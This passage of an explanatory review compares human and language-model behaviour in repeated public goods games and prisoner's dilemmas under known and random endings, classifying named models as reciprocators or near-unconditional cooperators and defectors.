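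Another strategy, All-or-None, recovers from mistakes and also resists ALLC. It contributes only if everybody or nobody contributed in the previous round, so after a single mistake, a group of All-or-None agents defects for one round and then returns to full contribution. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) let every possible rule based on the number of contributions in the previous round compete under random stopping, and All-or-None was the most successful.

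If one member is ALLC, it keeps contributing alone after the mistake, so the next round is not unanimous and the All-or-None agents go on keeping their tokens. In the four-player game with $r = 2$, they earn 1.5 each per round while the ALLC agent earns 0.5. This payoff gap prevents ALLC from spreading by drift.

An ALLD agent among All-or-None partners earns 2.5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.75, compared with 2 for a contributor in a group without defectors. Chen and colleagues cite $r \geq 2n/(n+1)$ as the general condition for All-or-None to be an equilibrium in very long games, which means $r$ must be at least 1.6 for four players. All-or-None still needs a critical share of the population before it can grow against ALLD, and Pinheiro and colleagues find that this share falls as $r$ rises.

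### What a population of two types leaves out

A model with only ALLC and ALLD correctly describes agents that always contribute or never do. Applied to a more varied population, it leaves out the effect of the stopping rule, which matters once some agents reciprocate and others count rounds. It also leaves out the threshold share, so it cannot show that two populations under identical rules can end up in opposite states because they started from different mixtures.

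Adding one reciprocator doesn't fully solve the problem. García and Traulsen compare the set of ALLC, ALLD and Tit for Tat with the set of all strategies that respond to the partner's last move. The three-strategy model has a modest but noticeable bias towards cooperation. In the larger set, even a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects can be about as common as ALLD. They recommend including every strategy that uses the same information and using selection to determine which ones matter.

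Listing every possible strategy is easy if the rules depend only on the previous round's contributions, because there are just 64 such rules for a group of four. If the rule can also vary with the round number, there are $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, rules for a six-round game. A modeller could limit the list to strategies that real agents use, but García and Traulsen doubt that the algorithmic details of commercial agents will ever be fully transparent.

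## Experiments with people under fixed and random endings

People can react to what others did and count the rounds that remain, so the stopping rule can change how they play. At least three public goods experiments have compared known and random endings. In all three, contributions started at similar levels under both rules and fell more sharply before a known end. Their results differ on whether random stopping raises contributions over the whole session.

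### Similar starts and different finishes

Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, used almost exactly the four-player game with $r = 2$. They put 180 undergraduates into fixed groups of four and gave each player five tokens per round. A player earned \$1 for each token they kept, and every group member earned \$0.50 for each token contributed. Fifteen groups knew they would play six rounds, and another fifteen knew they would play eleven. For the remaining fifteen, an experimenter threw a die for each group after every round, and the game continued with probability 5/6, which gives an expected length of six rounds.

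The table shows average contributions per player, out of five tokens:

| Round | Six known rounds | Eleven known rounds | Die | Groups still playing under the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.92 | 13 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 8 | | 1.65 | 2.35 | 5 |
| 10 | | 1.05 | 2.69 | 4 |
| 11 | | 0.48 | 2.67 | 3 |

Contributions did not differ significantly between the three conditions in any of the first five rounds. In round six, the groups that were about to finish contributed about half as much as the others. The groups with 11 rounds had played just as long by then, so the drop depended on how many rounds were left.

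The late-round figures for games ended by a die come from very few groups, which could have been unusually generous. To check this, Anderson and colleagues compared early contributions. The five groups that lasted at least seven rounds had contributed an average of 2.5 tokens in the first three rounds, compared with 2.9 in the groups that stopped sooner. Late contributions therefore probably didn't stay high just because the die happened to keep the more generous groups playing.

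Random stopping prevented the collapse but didn't produce full cooperation. Players whose game ended by a die roll contributed only a little over half their tokens, even though the continuation probability of 5/6 was far above the 1/3 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in this game.

The other two experiments found a similar difference late in the game. Tan and Wei (2014), in *Voluntary contribution mechanism played over an infinite horizon*, compared ten known rounds with a continuation probability of 0.9, in groups of five with an MPCR of 0.5. First-round contributions were similar, but contributions fell steeply late in the game only when players knew which round was last. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, had people play 15 games, with new groups each time. Each game had either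 five known rounds or a continuation probability of 0.8. As players gained experience, they contributed much less in a known last round than in a randomly determined one.

### Why the overall averages disagree

Anderson and colleagues found that contributions over all rounds averaged 2.72 tokens when a die roll decided the ending and 2.07 when players knew the ending in advance, a significant difference. Tan and Wei found no significant overall difference, and Lugovskyy and colleagues found no consistent one.

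Part of the 0.65-token gap comes from when the groups stopped. Nine of the fifteen groups whose games ended by a die roll finished before round five, while contributions were still high in every condition. The overall average gives each of these short games as much weight as an 11-round game. The 11-round groups averaged 1.88 tokens over their whole session. Cutting off their round-by-round averages at the lengths the die produced raises that figure to 2.31 and shrinks their gap with the die groups from 0.84 to 0.42.

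Random stopping can also coincide with lower contributions. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, reproduce the cooperation rates from the experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues, in per cent:

| Group size | MPCR | Five known rounds | Random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 44.3 |
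| 2 | 0.6 | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| 2, all-or-nothing choice | 0.6 | 54.5 | 41.2 |

Only the first and last differences are significant. Under random stopping, groups of four cooperated more and pairs cooperated less. The strength of the incentive doesn't explain this, because random stopping should have increased cooperation more among pairs. Grim trigger requires a continuation probability of only 0.67 for pairs, compared with 0.78 in the first row, which is barely below the actual 0.8.

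The studies also differ in how many games people played, but this probably doesn't explain why Anderson and colleagues found the clearest overall effect. Their participants played one game, while Tan and Wei's played two and Lugovskyy and colleagues' played 15. Playing more games usually lowers contributions when the end is known. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, it also makes people respond more strongly to the continuation probability. Both tendencies should have made the gap between known and random endings smaller in a single game.

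Playing several games gives groups with a known end a fresh start each time, which raises their average. The stakes also differed. Participants earned about \$7 a round in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues and at most \$0.50 in the others. These differences all occur together, so the three experiments can't show which of them matters.

Evidence from prisoner's dilemmas is also mixed. Anderson and colleagues report that a 2018 survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that random stopping generally raises cooperation, especially once people have played several games. But Normann and Wallace kept the actual number of periods nearly the same for most of their pairs and found no significant difference between known, unknown and random endings.

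### People learn from how long games happened to last

People respond to the lengths of the games they have experienced, although in theory only the continuation probability should matter, because past lengths do not help predict the next one. Mengel and colleagues analysed 103 sessions of prisoner's dilemma experiments with random stopping. They called a session's start long if more than two thirds of the games in its first third reached at least the median length implied by the continuation probability. In the rest of the session, people cooperated in the first round of about 46 per cent of games after a long start and 32 per cent otherwise.

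The same thing seems to have happened in the public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues, who drew only three sequences of game lengths. The first five games averaged 4.4 rounds in one sequence and 6.0 and 6.6 in the other two, although the averages over all 15 games were nearly equal. Cooperation was below the known-end level in all four versions of the game after short early games, but above it in three of the four after long early games. Mengel and colleagues think the original conclusion of no consistent overall effect would probably hold if researchers drew many sequences.

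Mengel and colleagues also ran new sessions of the near-continuous prisoner's dilemma by Bigoni and colleagues, in which a known end had produced more cooperation than a random one. With a known length of 20 seconds, people cooperated 54 per cent of the time. With random stopping and the original sequence of lengths, they cooperated 40 per cent of the time. Mengel and colleagues then replaced each long game with a correspondingly short one and each short game with a long one. Cooperation rose to 51 per cent, which was no longer significantly different from the rate with a known end. When they drew lengths separately for each pair, people cooperated 47 per cent of the time.

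People may also expect a random game to end near its average length. When a die determined the ending, contributions fell from 2.73 tokens in round four to 1.83 in round five and then recovered. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some players worked out that the game was likely to last six rounds and defected just before then. This would be a mistake, because a group that reaches round five can still expect to play six more rounds, counting round five.

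The evidence for this is weak because only six groups played round five. Part of the drop also came from four groups having just stopped. Among the five groups that played at least seven rounds, contributions fell only from 2.5 to 2.0.

Three groups in the die-roll condition were still playing when time began to run out, so the experimenters announced that the game would continue with probability 1/6 instead of 5/6. If participants knew how long the session was supposed to take, they could have anticipated a change like this, which would make the game closer to capped random stopping.

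### Why contributions fall before a known end

In 1988, James Andreoni tested whether contributions decline because people gradually learn that keeping their tokens pays more. After what groups thought was their last round, he told them they would play again. Contributions jumped back up and then declined once more. Learning alone can't easily explain this restart effect, because people wouldn't forget what they had learned when the experimenter announced more rounds.

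Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, explain both the decline and the restart with a model of two kinds of player. Selfish players care only about their own money. Reciprocal players want to match what others contribute, counting both past rounds and the current one. Everyone knows each player's type, so no selfish player is pretending to be reciprocal.

A selfish player has a reason to contribute early, because this makes the reciprocal players contribute more later. The benefit shrinks as the end approaches, since reciprocal players have fewer rounds left to respond. Selfish players therefore reduce their contributions, and reciprocal players follow. In the last round, selfish players contribute nothing, but reciprocal players may contribute something because they also respond to earlier rounds. An unexpected restart adds rounds in which others can respond, so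 contributing becomes worthwhile again.

Random stopping would remove the reason for this decline, because the expected number of remaining rounds never shrinks. It would also explain why Tan and Wei saw no jump after an unexpected restart in the random condition. Those players did not expect the game to end in a particular round, so the restart gave them no new reason to contribute.

Ambrus and Pathak tested parts of the model with 140 people who played ten-round games in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. In some sessions, each group had a one-in-four chance of staying together for another ten rounds. When experienced players restarted with the same group, they contributed on average 0.73 more tokens in the second round for each additional token in the others' average first-round contribution.

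We can use this figure to work out the incentive to contribute. Contributing an extra token costs a player 0.6 tokens. It raises the average contribution that each of the three other players sees by a third of a token, so together they contribute 0.73 tokens more in the next round. The player gets back 0.4 of that, about 0.29 tokens, or roughly half the cost. A selfish player would therefore gain from contributing only if the effect lasted beyond one round. Ambrus and Pathak think it probably does, but they did not estimate the later effects because by then everyone is responding to everyone else.

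Players in these groups also anticipated the end-game effect. Before restarted games, experienced participants forecast that the others would contribute an average of 10.9 tokens in round one, 7.1 in round five and 2.2 in round ten. The actual averages were 10.4, 4.8 and 1.6. Eleven of the 16 forecasts for round ten were zero, and every participant who made such a forecast still contributed in round one.

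The model also predicts that selfish players stop contributing first. Ambrus and Pathak identified selfish and reciprocal people in advance, using a separate game in which one player could return a gift from another. Those who returned the least made their last contribution in round 5.2 on average, and those who returned the most in round 7.4.

A small chance of continuing did little to keep contributions up in the tenth round. Before any restart, players knew that their group had a 0.25 probability of playing ten more rounds together. In the groups that did continue, contributions in round ten averaged only about 2 of 20 tokens. A random continuation may do less to sustain contributions when it comes after a clear break than when it could come after any round.

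### Defecting earlier with experience

Conditional cooperation explains a decline in cooperation within one game. Over many games, people can also learn when others will defect and try to defect first. In an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, people played 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Many learned to cooperate until shortly before the end of a game, then began to defect earlier in later games.

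Later experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether cooperation falls with experience. Embrey and colleagues combined the earlier data with a new experiment and found two changes that partly offset each other. With experience, more people learn to cooperate in the early rounds, but those who cooperate start defecting sooner. Total cooperation can therefore rise even as defection spreads from the last rounds to earlier ones. Players settle on threshold strategies, cooperating with a cooperative partner up to a certain round and then defecting.

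These thresholds move slowly. More than 200 students played 20 to 30 games each in the new experiment, and Embrey and colleagues judged that cooperation would disappear too slowly to observe in a normal laboratory session. Mao and colleagues ran an experiment for a month, long enough to test whether the process continues, and found that it stopped after about a week.

Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 of their 94 players, whom they call resilient cooperators. In at least 80 per cent of their games from day seven onwards, these players cooperated until their partner defected. Most of the others started with this strategy but later began defecting in round ten, then in round nine, and in some cases in round eight or seven. Cooperating for most of the game was still worthwhile because almost 40 per cent of the population were resilient cooperators. A player who defected much earlier would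 lose several rounds of mutual cooperation whenever they met a resilient cooperator.

From the second day on, the resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the players who defected near the end, and many said afterwards that they had knowingly resisted the temptation to defect first. They stayed in the experiment however little they earned, but in an evolutionary model their share would shrink and unravelling could start again.

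The same share of resilient cooperators might not be enough in a larger group. If 40 per cent of players are resilient, both players are resilient in 16 per cent of random pairs, which is close to the share of games in which nobody defected. All four players would be resilient in less than 3 per cent of random groups of four. Conditional cooperators in groups of four would usually see someone defect before the end, though more tolerant ones might keep cooperating.

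### People who resemble ALLC and ALLD

Most participants in these experiments behaved like neither ALLC nor ALLD players. In the restarted games that Ambrus and Pathak ran with their most experienced players, 16 per cent contributed nothing in round one and 88 per cent contributed nothing in round ten. The two figures would be equal in a group of only ALLC and ALLD players. At most 16 per cent could have been ALLD, and at most 12 per cent ALLC. At least 72 per cent contributed in round one but not in round ten.

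Even the people whom Ambrus and Pathak classified as selfish were not ALLD. They had returned nothing in the gift game, but in the public goods game they contributed 5.4 of 20 tokens on average. They gave 7.2 in groups with three reciprocal members and 4.8 in groups where most members were selfish. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, only one of 94 people defected in every round. The resilient cooperators look most like ALLC, but they stopped cooperating with a partner who defected, so they were strict reciprocators.

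The stopping rule may affect how much personal attitudes matter. Anderson and colleagues asked participants about recycling and their involvement in social and environmental organisations. In the 11-round games, participants who scored highest on these questions contributed 2.1 tokens and those who scored lowest contributed 1.3. When a die roll decided whether the game continued, the two groups contributed almost the same, 2.6 and 2.7 tokens. A self-interested player has a reason to contribute under random stopping, which could explain why the difference disappeared. But the difference was also small in the six-round games, and survey answers are a rough measure of attitudes.

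Random stopping also makes it harder to recognise conditional behaviour. When people knew when the game would end, they contributed more after the rest of their group had contributed more. Anderson and colleagues found no significant response of this kind when a die decided the ending, although the difference between the conditions wasn't significant either in their fuller statistical model.

When a die determined the end of the game, the average contribution stayed near half of the tokens for most of the game. A flat average under random stopping is poor evidence that players are unconditional, even though a population with equal numbers of ALLC and ALLD would produce the same average in every round. The groups with known ends came from the same student population, and their contributions collapsed, so many of these students must have been counting rounds or reacting to others. Telling the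 same players which round is the last is a better test, because ALLC and ALLD would not change their behaviour.

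## What language models do near a known or unknown end

Researchers can test whether a language model is unconditional by giving it prompts that state the length of a session, give a continuation probability or omit the length. A model that contributes different amounts under these prompts, or stops contributing in a round it has been told is the last, is neither ALLC nor ALLD. Unravelling is harder to test because the agents have to play many sessions.

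The experiment with the most language models uses only games with a known end, and the best comparison of known and random ends covers only one family of fairly small models.

### A known length or an open end

Teo ran that comparison with groups of four copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download. Each agent had 20 tokens per round and an MPCR of 0.4. One prompt described a task lasting ten rounds. Another described a task with no fixed end, in which play would continue with probability 0.8 after each round.

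Only the largest instruction-trained model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed more under the open-ended prompt. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens, depending on the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Smaller instruction-trained models and base models of every size, which have no instruction training, contributed about the same under both prompts.

The large model contributed more in the open-ended sessions, as theory predicts. With $r = 1.6$, grim trigger can sustain full contribution if the continuation probability $w$ is at least 0.5, and here it was 0.8. Game length does not explain the higher contributions, since the open-ended sessions had an expected length of five rounds and the others lasted ten.

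Teo thinks the model associates open-ended games with cooperation and doesn't work out what the continuation probability implies. The experiment can't confirm this because it used only one probability. A prompt with $w = 0.2$ would help test this, because the game would still be open-ended but selfish players would no longer have enough reason to contribute.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* reports a larger experiment, with 108 sessions of ten agents each. Half the prompts gave the length as exactly ten rounds, and the other half stated that the game would continue indefinitely, but every session stopped after round ten. The study plots contributions separately for the two conditions but reports no estimate of the difference between them.

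Such an estimate would have been useful because agents keep their wealth from round to round. If everyone contributes half of what they have, wealth doubles each round, and each agent enters round ten with 512 times its initial tokens. Contributions could fall because the stakes are higher, even if the agents ignore the approaching end. Stakes can grow in the same way under both prompts, so comparing the two would help separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of the approaching end.

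The study gives clearer results on ALLC. Some groups included one or two scripted ALLC agents, which contributed all their wealth in every round. The rest of the group ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In the baseline condition without scripted agents, the share of wealth the models contributed fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One ALLC agent almost cancelled this decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point per round.

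As in the ordinary game, an ALLC agent never earns more than any other member of its group. It can raise contributions among models that respond to others, but still be replaced if agents copy the group's highest earner.

An open end doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of a model play repeated social dilemmas, including a public goods game. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, and sessions could last up to 500 rounds. The experimenters varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

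In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer. In the public goods game, for example, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 83 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 46 per cent when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more. The chance of another round was the same throughout, so the horizon can't explain these differences. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with invented cooperative rounds and kept the prompt the same length, much of the lost cooperation returned.

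A decline in cooperation within a short session is harder to interpret because the agent's record of past rounds grows as the end approaches. In an ordinary ten-round game, an agent sees one past round in round two and nine in round ten. If a model cooperates less as its record of past defections grows, it may seem to be responding to the end when it is responding to the record. A decline before a known end is therefore stronger evidence of an end-game effect if the same model doesn't decline under an open end.

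### What happens in the last round

Teo also tested the last round by adding "This is the final round" to the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats that exception as noise. The model therefore responded to the kind of horizon but apparently not to its position in the game.

However, the test may have been too weak to show this. The example prompt that Teo prints describes a ten-round task, lists the results of only two rounds and then announces the final round, which could confuse a model. Teo's prompts for ordinary rounds also omit the current round number, so an agent has to work it out from the history.

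*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used clearer prompts, which gave both the current round and the total number of rounds. It tested 25 models from seven developers. The cooperation games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three four-player public goods games and a few other dilemmas. The next table shows how often selected models cooperated, in per cent. The first two columns cover rounds just after the opponent cooperated or defected.

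| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
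| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro showed a sharp end-game effect, cooperating in 33 of 61 sessions in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no end-game effect, cooperating in 40 of 72 sessions in round nine and 41 in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

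The result for GPT-4.1 fits a separate test in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. After the ten rounds, each agent played a single round with nine strangers, so nobody could respond to its choice. GPT-4.1 contributed very little, DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of 10 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still contributed a lot. GPT-4.1 seems to stop cooperating when no further rounds follow, whether it is finishing a long game or playing a single round.

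### Why Claude Opus 4.6 is not ALLC

Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocates, even in the last round. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and only 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. Its steady 57 per cent cooperation rate does not make it an ALLC agent, which would cooperate in every session, including after a defection.

The 57 per cent therefore depends heavily on the opponents. In Affonso's study, the nine most advanced models played only against scripted strategies such as Tit for Tat, grim trigger, ALLC, ALLD and random play. If Claude Opus 4.6 responded in round ten as it did in the rest of the game, it would reach 57 per cent when about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. The same behaviour would produce a higher figure against more cooperative opponents.

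The opponents may also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation fell from 79 per cent in round five to 56 per cent in round nine. Some of them defected at random or retaliated, and a reciprocator would defect in response. The opponents followed scripted strategies that did not count rounds, so none of them defected because the end was near.

Affonso suggests that the recent Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, based in part on their written reasoning, which refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso acknowledges that the models may instead not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. Both explanations fit the data, and under either one, a model that cooperates in round ten receives a lower payoff than it would by defecting.

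The figures for these advanced models are also less precise than they look, because each model played every combination of game and opponent only once. Affonso pools all the cooperation games, and most of the sessions were probably prisoner's dilemmas, since those games had thirteen scripted opponents each and most of the others had only a few. The results don't show how Claude Opus 4.6 would behave in the last round of a four-player public goods game, where it couldn't single out one defector.

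### Defection without a reason to defect

A model that defects in the last round may be responding to the fact that nobody can retaliate, or repeating a pattern from its training data, in which players defect at the end of such games. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested these explanations by changing the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always paid more than defecting.

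Players in this game have no incentive to defect, so one who understood the payoffs would cooperate in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in rounds one to nine but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable data defected in the final round.

For these models, the end-game effect is at least partly a learned habit, so it may appear in games where the theory gives no reason for it, or fail to appear where the theory predicts it. This experiment didn't include Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether they would pass the same test.

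### Whether contributions decline before the end

Most of the language models in these experiments don't show the gradual decline in contributions that is typical of human groups.

Bin Tareaf had four copies of the same model play ten rounds of a public goods game with an MPCR of 0.4. Of the eleven models that completed enough sessions for a comparison, seven contributed more in round ten than in round one, three contributed exactly the same and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. Llama 3.1 8B's contributions rose from 55 to 97 per cent of its endowment. In the same game, contributions by a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators fell from 48 to 7 per cent.

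Even Qwen3-32B doesn't closely match human behaviour. It contributed 15 per cent of its endowment at the start and nothing at the end, whereas human groups typically start near half and still contribute about 15 per cent in round ten.

Teo's results support the same conclusion. Average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round over ten rounds at every model size, while the human comparison group's fell by 0.91 per round. Contributions declined in only a few settings, all of which used a 3-billion-parameter model and a prompt that described the other players as rivals.

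The models can respond to others, so a lack of that ability doesn't explain this result. When Teo's prompt stated how much the other members would contribute, the 32-billion-parameter model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in the others' average, about as much as human conditional cooperators do. In the repeated game, however, its contributions didn't decline over the rounds as people's do.

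The two studies agree on the overall direction, but Teo's gives better evidence about the end of the game because its standard prompt stated that there would be ten rounds. The main text of Bin Tareaf's article doesn't specify whether the agents in the public goods game knew the number of rounds. If they didn't, rising contributions in round ten don't contradict the theory of the end-game effect. The same caution applies to the games that Pechon-Elkins and Chun re-examined, in which models cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15.

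### Whether defection moves to earlier rounds

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 behave much like a type that reciprocates through round nine and defects in round ten. Backward induction would have led them to defect in round nine too, but neither shows any sign of doing so. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated as often in round nine as in round eight, and GPT-4.1 only slightly less often.

However, their opponents gave them no reason to take it. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting on a cooperator pays 5. Against Tit for Tat, waiting until round ten to defect earns 32 points. Defecting in round nine as well earns only 30, because Tit for Tat then defects in round ten. The best response to this opponent is therefore to cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten.

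*SODE* tests whether defection spreads when the same agents play many sessions. Five agents play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, and the prompt states the number of rounds. Agents see anonymous records of earlier sessions, so they could learn that others defect near the end and try to defect first, as people do.

The study found no clear pattern of this kind. Its five models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, often switched back and forth between cooperation and defection or defected early for no obvious reason. The round of first defection is therefore much harder to interpret in these models than in people, who usually cooperate for most of the game and then stop.

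Suppose an agent ignores both its partner and the round number and defects at random in 10 per cent of rounds. In ten-round sessions, its first defection comes in round 6.9 on average, counting sessions without a defection as round 11. This could be mistaken for an agent that stops cooperating well before the end, even though it is just as likely to cooperate in round ten as in round one. The average can also fall over time if the agent becomes more random, so researchers need the full sequence of choices to distinguish random defection from unravelling.

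### Agents instructed to keep cooperating

In *SODE*, some groups included two agents prompted to be resilient cooperators, like those Mao and colleagues found among people. These agents were explicitly prompted to avoid defecting near the end, so their late cooperation shows only that they followed instructions. The important result is how the other three agents in the group responded.

The effect of resilient cooperators depended on the type of model. Three of the five were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. With resilient cooperators in the group, the other reasoning agents cooperated about 9 percentage points more often and first defected 0.6 rounds later on average. Agents based on the two instruction-tuned models cooperated about 10 points less often and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier.

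Individual models differed widely from these averages. Qwen3-8B's first defection moved 1.3 rounds later, while Olmo-3-7B, another reasoning model, hardly changed. Gemma-3-12B accounts for nearly all of the earlier defection among the instruction-tuned models. With so few models, the results don't establish a general difference between reasoning and instruction-tuned models.

The resilient cooperators weren't ALLC either. Their instructions were to respond to defection with mild, temporary retaliation and then return to cooperation. They also cooperated less in groups where three of the five agents lacked these instructions than in groups where all five had them. For Gemma-3-12B, cooperation was 24 percentage points lower in the mixed groups, and the first defection came more than six rounds earlier. A language model asked to keep cooperating can therefore still be very sensitive to its partners.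 A developer who wants a real ALLC agent would have to script its choices, as *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* did.

Reminding Qwen3-8B that the best choice for one round might not give the highest total had a larger effect on when it defected. The reasoning models in *SODE* often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and concluded that defecting was best, without considering how the partner might react. With the reminder in its prompt, Qwen3-8B cooperated more and defected later. The reminder had a weaker and less consistent effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

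Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result by retraining a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate was 15 to 79 percentage points higher than before retraining, depending on the game. However, 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned partly to cooperate, not only to look ahead.

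### Which models resemble ALLC or ALLD

Affonso's data provide the best basis for classifying models because they include responses to both cooperation and defection. None of the 25 models comes close to ALLC. Ministral 14B had the highest rate of cooperation after a defection, at 24 per cent, and it cooperated less than half the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

GPT-5 Nano is very close to ALLD. Over 378 sessions, it cooperated after 2.1 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves and 1.0 per cent of their defections. Affonso also calls Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 Mini unconditional defectors, but this is less convincing. GPT-5 Mini cooperated almost four times as often after cooperation as after defection, although both rates were low.

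Most of the other models are conditional cooperators to some degree, and some also base their choices on the round number. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reciprocate to the end. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 reciprocate until the last round and then defect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between these groups, since it cooperated in 53 of 87 sessions in round nine and 28 in round ten.

Llama 3.3 70B fits none of these types. It cooperated 14 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22 per cent after defection. Some smaller models in *SODE* also responded only weakly to their partners. Olmo-3-7B, for example, cooperated 9 percentage points more often after mutual cooperation than after its partner had exploited it. Such a model is nearly unconditional, but it is neither ALLC nor ALLD because it cooperates at an intermediate rate.

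Models can also look like ALLC when researchers test them only against copies of themselves. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B contributed everything in the first and last rounds. Reciprocators would do the same in such a group, so researchers have to include defectors to distinguish reciprocators from ALLC.

Evidence from two studies suggests that whether Qwen3-8B looks like ALLC, ALLD or a strict reciprocator depends on how it is run. Bin Tareaf switched off the model's optional reasoning mode, and it cooperated in every round of the standard prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points. In *SODE*, where it wrote out its reasoning, it cooperated 93 percentage points more often after mutual cooperation than after being exploited.

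Reasoning doesn't always have such a large effect. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning, and their overall cooperation rates changed by only 0.5 and 2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that removing step-by-step reasoning often made cooperation fall less as the visible history grew. These results don't all fit a general rule that reasoning makes models defect.

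Cooperation can also depend on the game and on small changes to the prompt. Qwen3-4B contributed everything in the public goods game but defected in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less in the prisoner's dilemma, although the payoffs and wording were the same. Such formal changes had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the prompt's content had one in 56 of 111.

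An agent that can't see past rounds can't respond to what others did, so it has to behave unconditionally. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, most models without visible history almost never cooperated in the public goods game. Removing an agent's memory may therefore turn a conditional cooperator into something close to ALLD.

Software errors can also make agents look unconditional. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return empty answers, which their program replaced with a fixed action. A model that had failed to answer could therefore look as if it always made the same choice. They had to withdraw their published profile of one model, Kimi K2, for this reason.

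### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Affonso tested in early 2026 or before. None of the studies includes the newer generations that developers have released since. The direct comparison of known and random ends covers only Qwen 2.5, which is older still.

Extrapolating from one generation to the next would be risky. Among OpenAI's smaller models, average cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Even closely related models can differ. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.4. Replacing the model behind an agent could therefore turn the agent from a reciprocator into something close to ALLD, even if its instructions stay the same.

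## How deployed agents' sessions end and which models get copied

In these experiments, the researchers decided when each game would stop and what the models knew about it. A deployed agent's session can end because a budget runs out, a user closes it, a computer fails or the work is finished. Each of these endings resembles one of the stopping rules, though rarely exactly:

| How the session ends | What an agent can know beforehand | Closest stopping rule |
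|---|---|---|
| At a limit on text, turns or time, with a countdown | Roughly how much is left | Capped, with a cap this agent knows |
| At the same kind of limit, without a countdown | At most that some limit exists | Fixed end unknown to the players |
| A user closes the session or a fault stops it | Usually nothing | Random and group-wide |
| One agent runs out of room while the others continue | Perhaps its own remaining room | Individual exit |
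| The agents finish the job | How much work is left | Stopping that depends on behaviour |

A round would be any occasion when an agent can add to a shared resource or hold back. No public dataset records such occasions. The available evidence covers how long sessions last, why they stop and which limits developers can set.

### What agents know about their budgets

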